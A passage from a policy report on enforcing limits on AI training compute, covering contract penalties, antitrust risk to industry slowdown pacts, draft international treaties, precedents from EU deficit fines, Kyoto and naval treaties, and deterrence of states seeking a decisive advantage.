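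American courts usually allow less. They ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. In the earlier example of two developers racing for a $4 billion prize, a developer that breaches the limit gains $2 billion at its rival's expense, so agreed damages of $2 billion would be a reasonable estimate of the loss. But if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the payment has to exceed $4 billion to deter the breach, and a court could strike that down as a penalty.

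The rule does favour a payment that rises with the size of the excess, because courts are suspicious of a clause that sets the same sum for trivial and serious breaches. In California, where several of the leading companies are based, the company challenging the clause must also prove that the clause was unreasonable when the parties signed.

In England, the rule against penalties applies only to payments for breaking a contract. Companies could therefore agree to let each other exceed the limit for a fee, which would be easier to collect than a penalty, but the fee would then be a price for exceeding the limit rather than a sanction.

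### Competition law

A more serious obstacle is that the agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain in a separate analysis of pacing agreements that a court could see one as competitors agreeing to restrict output. If limiting production were its only purpose, the agreement would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

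Penalties could make the agreement look more like a cartel. A cartel's members always have a reason to produce more than their share, so a lawyer suing one would look for a system that detects and punishes excess output. A company that exceeded the limit could also refuse to pay on the ground that the limit was unlawful, and a court that found the agreement illegal wouldn't enforce the penalty.

Lawyers disagree about how likely this is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe and that such agreements eventually increase output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about a slowdown instead of shared safety protocols. He says competition economists look first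 at whether output falls, not at the motive. The article also mentions that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

American officials seem unwilling to grant an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current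 and former officials generally think existing law already allows companies to share information about threats, but that agreeing on the pace of development is much riskier.

Official guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown and made subscriptions less valuable (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). In November, a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion for keeping their agreement, which might be more than the penalty any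 of them would face for breaking it.

In November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They argue that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering the public. If the nonprofits win, the limit would be enforceable without any agreement between the companies, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys a court order. However, using the law this way would be unusual.

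Legislation is the cleanest way to avoid the antitrust problem. If a statute sets the limit and the fine, companies don't have to agree on them.

### What two draft treaties provide

States can make agreements with each other that companies can't, but they have even fewer ways to collect a penalty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed proposal, a draft agreement from MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The training run used as an example throughout this report would be 1,300 times over the limit.

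These limits are so low that fines would be a poor penalty. A run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Exceeding it by 30 per cent would therefore cost about $300,000 more, and even a fine of several times that amount would be negligible for any state.

A state that discovers a run over the limit has to report it and halt it, and the run can resume only with the treaty agency's approval, under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, an online version of the draft. If one state suspects another, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council that governs the agreement can then rule that there was a violation. Article XI allows it to:

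- require more monitoring or restrictions
- "require relinquishment of AI hardware"
- "call for sanctions"
- recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers and seizing chips to military strikes

Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate". Except in emergencies, milder measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans have to come first.

The draft has no scale of penalties. A run slightly above 10^24 FLOP and one a thousand times larger could both lead to any of the four responses. Article IX does require states to punish banned research with penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation", but it gives no amounts, and the clause doesn't cover training runs.

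The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve any inspection of a suspected site by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also mentions an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. In practice, each would have to rely on its own intelligence and decide for itself how to respond.

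Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's compute-cap treaty, a shorter draft from 2023, also bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and it regulates those above 10^21. It provides no sanctions, but parties must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and must have tested plans for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. They settle disputes "by negotiation or by other peaceful means". Each state would regulate its own developers, and creating an international agency would require further negotiations.

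Either treaty could require every state to fine its own developers for violations, with minimum fines set by a common schedule. This would help against a company that broke the rules without its government's approval. It would be useless if the government wanted the company to succeed, because the government could return the fine as a subsidy.

### Deficit fines and the Kyoto deduction

The EU has tried fines between states. Its members are supposed to keep their yearly budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year. Under the original rules from 1997, a euro country that kept ignoring warnings had to deposit 0.2 per cent of GDP plus a tenth of its deficit above the limit, up to a total of 0.5 per cent. The deposit rose with the excess, as in a schedule of compute penalties, so a country with a 5 per cent deficit would have deposited 0.4 per cent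 of GDP. If the country still hadn't corrected its deficit after two years, it would normally lose the money.

In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving France and Germany a step closer to such penalties. The finance ministers didn't give the recommendations enough votes to pass, and put the procedure on hold instead. The Court of Justice annulled that decision the following year, but it couldn't make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations. Governments loosened the rules in 2005.

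A 2011 EU reform made fines harder to block. A fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a large majority of ministers reject it. In July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, which exposed them to fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about 2 billion euros for Spain. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. At last check, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

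The EU has, however, fined states for reporting false figures. It fined Spain 18.9 million euros in 2015 and Austria 26.8 million in 2018, in both cases because a regional government had misreported its finances. States may find it easier to punish a false report than a breach of a limit, because the facts are clearer and the fines smaller.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country whose emissions from 2008 to 2012 exceeded its target would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. The extra 0.3 tonnes works like interest of about 5 per cent a year for five years. The country would also have to submit a compliance plan and would lose the right to sell allowances, but it would not pay a fine.

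Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they were far above that target. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the commitment period ended. The environment minister said staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Japan and Russia remained members but didn't accept targets for the next period, so they would have had no new allowance from which to deduct an excess. Compute payback has the same weakness when a company plans no further large training run.

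MIRI's draft is meant to prevent this kind of exit. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the other members can still take Protective Actions against it. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires only six months' notice and an explanation.

### Penalties that other states can apply themselves

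A fine depends on the offender's willingness to pay, and a deduction works only if the offender stays in the agreement. Trade law has a better model. When a country loses a case at the World Trade Organization and doesn't change its policy, arbitrators can decide how much harm the policy is doing, and the injured country can then impose tariffs up to that amount. In 2019 they authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year over subsidies to Airbus, and the United States could collect those tariffs at its own ports.

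States in a compute agreement would have at least three responses of this kind.

| Response | How it could rise with the excess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips and chipmaking equipment | A longer ban | The offender keeps the chips it has |
| Suspend benefits such as technical support | More benefits, for longer | The offender may not need them |
| Match the excess | By the same percentage | More dangerous models everywhere |

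Some proposals already include withholding chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes an agreement whose members would restrict exports of advanced chips to outsiders and could receive technical help with their own AI systems. If a member broke the rules, the other members could treat it as an outsider until it complied again.

Suppose, as this reference's own illustration, that chip deliveries stopped for one month for every 10 per cent of excess. A state that exceeded the limit by 30 per cent would receive no new chips for three months. If its stock of chips normally doubles each year, it would then have about 16 per cent fewer than planned. By the IFP figures used earlier, the excess would give it a lead of only about 1.2 months, so the breach would probably not be worthwhile. But the penalty would hurt some states more than others, because the United States and its allies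 control much of the supply chain. China would need another way to put pressure on them, such as restricting exports of rare-earth metals.

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 is a precedent for matching. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let its members build larger ones if another country did. Japan hadn't signed and refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons. This didn't restrain Japan, but the others were no longer at a disadvantage. For AI, matching would remove the lead that makes a breach attractive. But if the danger comes from the models themselves, matching would also increase the danger, so matching is more useful as a threat than as a policy.

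### Responding to uncertain evidence

A state that has to infer a foreign training run from satellite images, electricity use and informants will make larger errors than an auditor with complete logs. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of cheating each year, and its rivals' intelligence services raise an alarm in 80 per cent of the years when it cheats and in 5 per cent of the years when it doesn't. Only 64 per cent of alarms would then be correct. A state that never cheated would still have a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm over ten years.

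If states responded to every alarm by withdrawing from the agreement or launching an air strike, the agreement probably wouldn't last. Pausing chip deliveries is a better response to weak evidence because the other states can resume them if they turn out to be wrong. They could move to harsher measures if the accused state refused an inspection or new evidence appeared. International law already requires countermeasures against a state that breaks its obligations to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.

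Even when the evidence is good, a proportionate response preserves marginal deterrence, as a rising penalty schedule does for companies.

### When a state expects a decisive advantage

The most serious objection to all of these penalties is that a state might think superintelligence would give it lasting military and economic dominance. It might then accept almost any sanction. Let v be the value it places on success, c the cost of the penalties if the others stop it in time, and q the chance that it finishes first. If it suffers the penalties only when it fails, a breach is worthwhile if

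q × v > (1 − q) × c

If a state values the prize at 100 times the harm from the penalties, it will go ahead whenever its chance of success is above about 1 per cent. Doubling the penalties would raise that threshold only to about 2 per cent.

Scher and colleagues reply that there is no prize to win, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and it would threaten the state that built it. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat. But they accept that some governments might not believe it, so their draft allows military action as a last resort. This is meant to make cheating less likely to succeed, rather than to increase the penalty for a failed attempt.

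Whether the others could act in time depends largely on how many chips the offender has. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would pass that limit in less than three hours, but would need about five months for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would leave time for an explanation, sanctions and perhaps a seizure of the chips. With a million chips, the same run would take 15 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would be safer in this respect if it dismantled its AI chips, because a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough.

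Political will is doubtful when the offender has nuclear weapons. The United States and China would each hesitate to attack the other's data centres, and both know it. Cyberattacks and chip bans are more believable threats, but they are less certain to stop a training run already under way.

The objection is much weaker for small breaches. An extra month's lead is unlikely to bring lasting dominance, so ordinary penalties could deter a state from seeking one. They might also help prevent a dash for superintelligence, since a government planning one may first exceed the limit slightly to see whether anyone notices.
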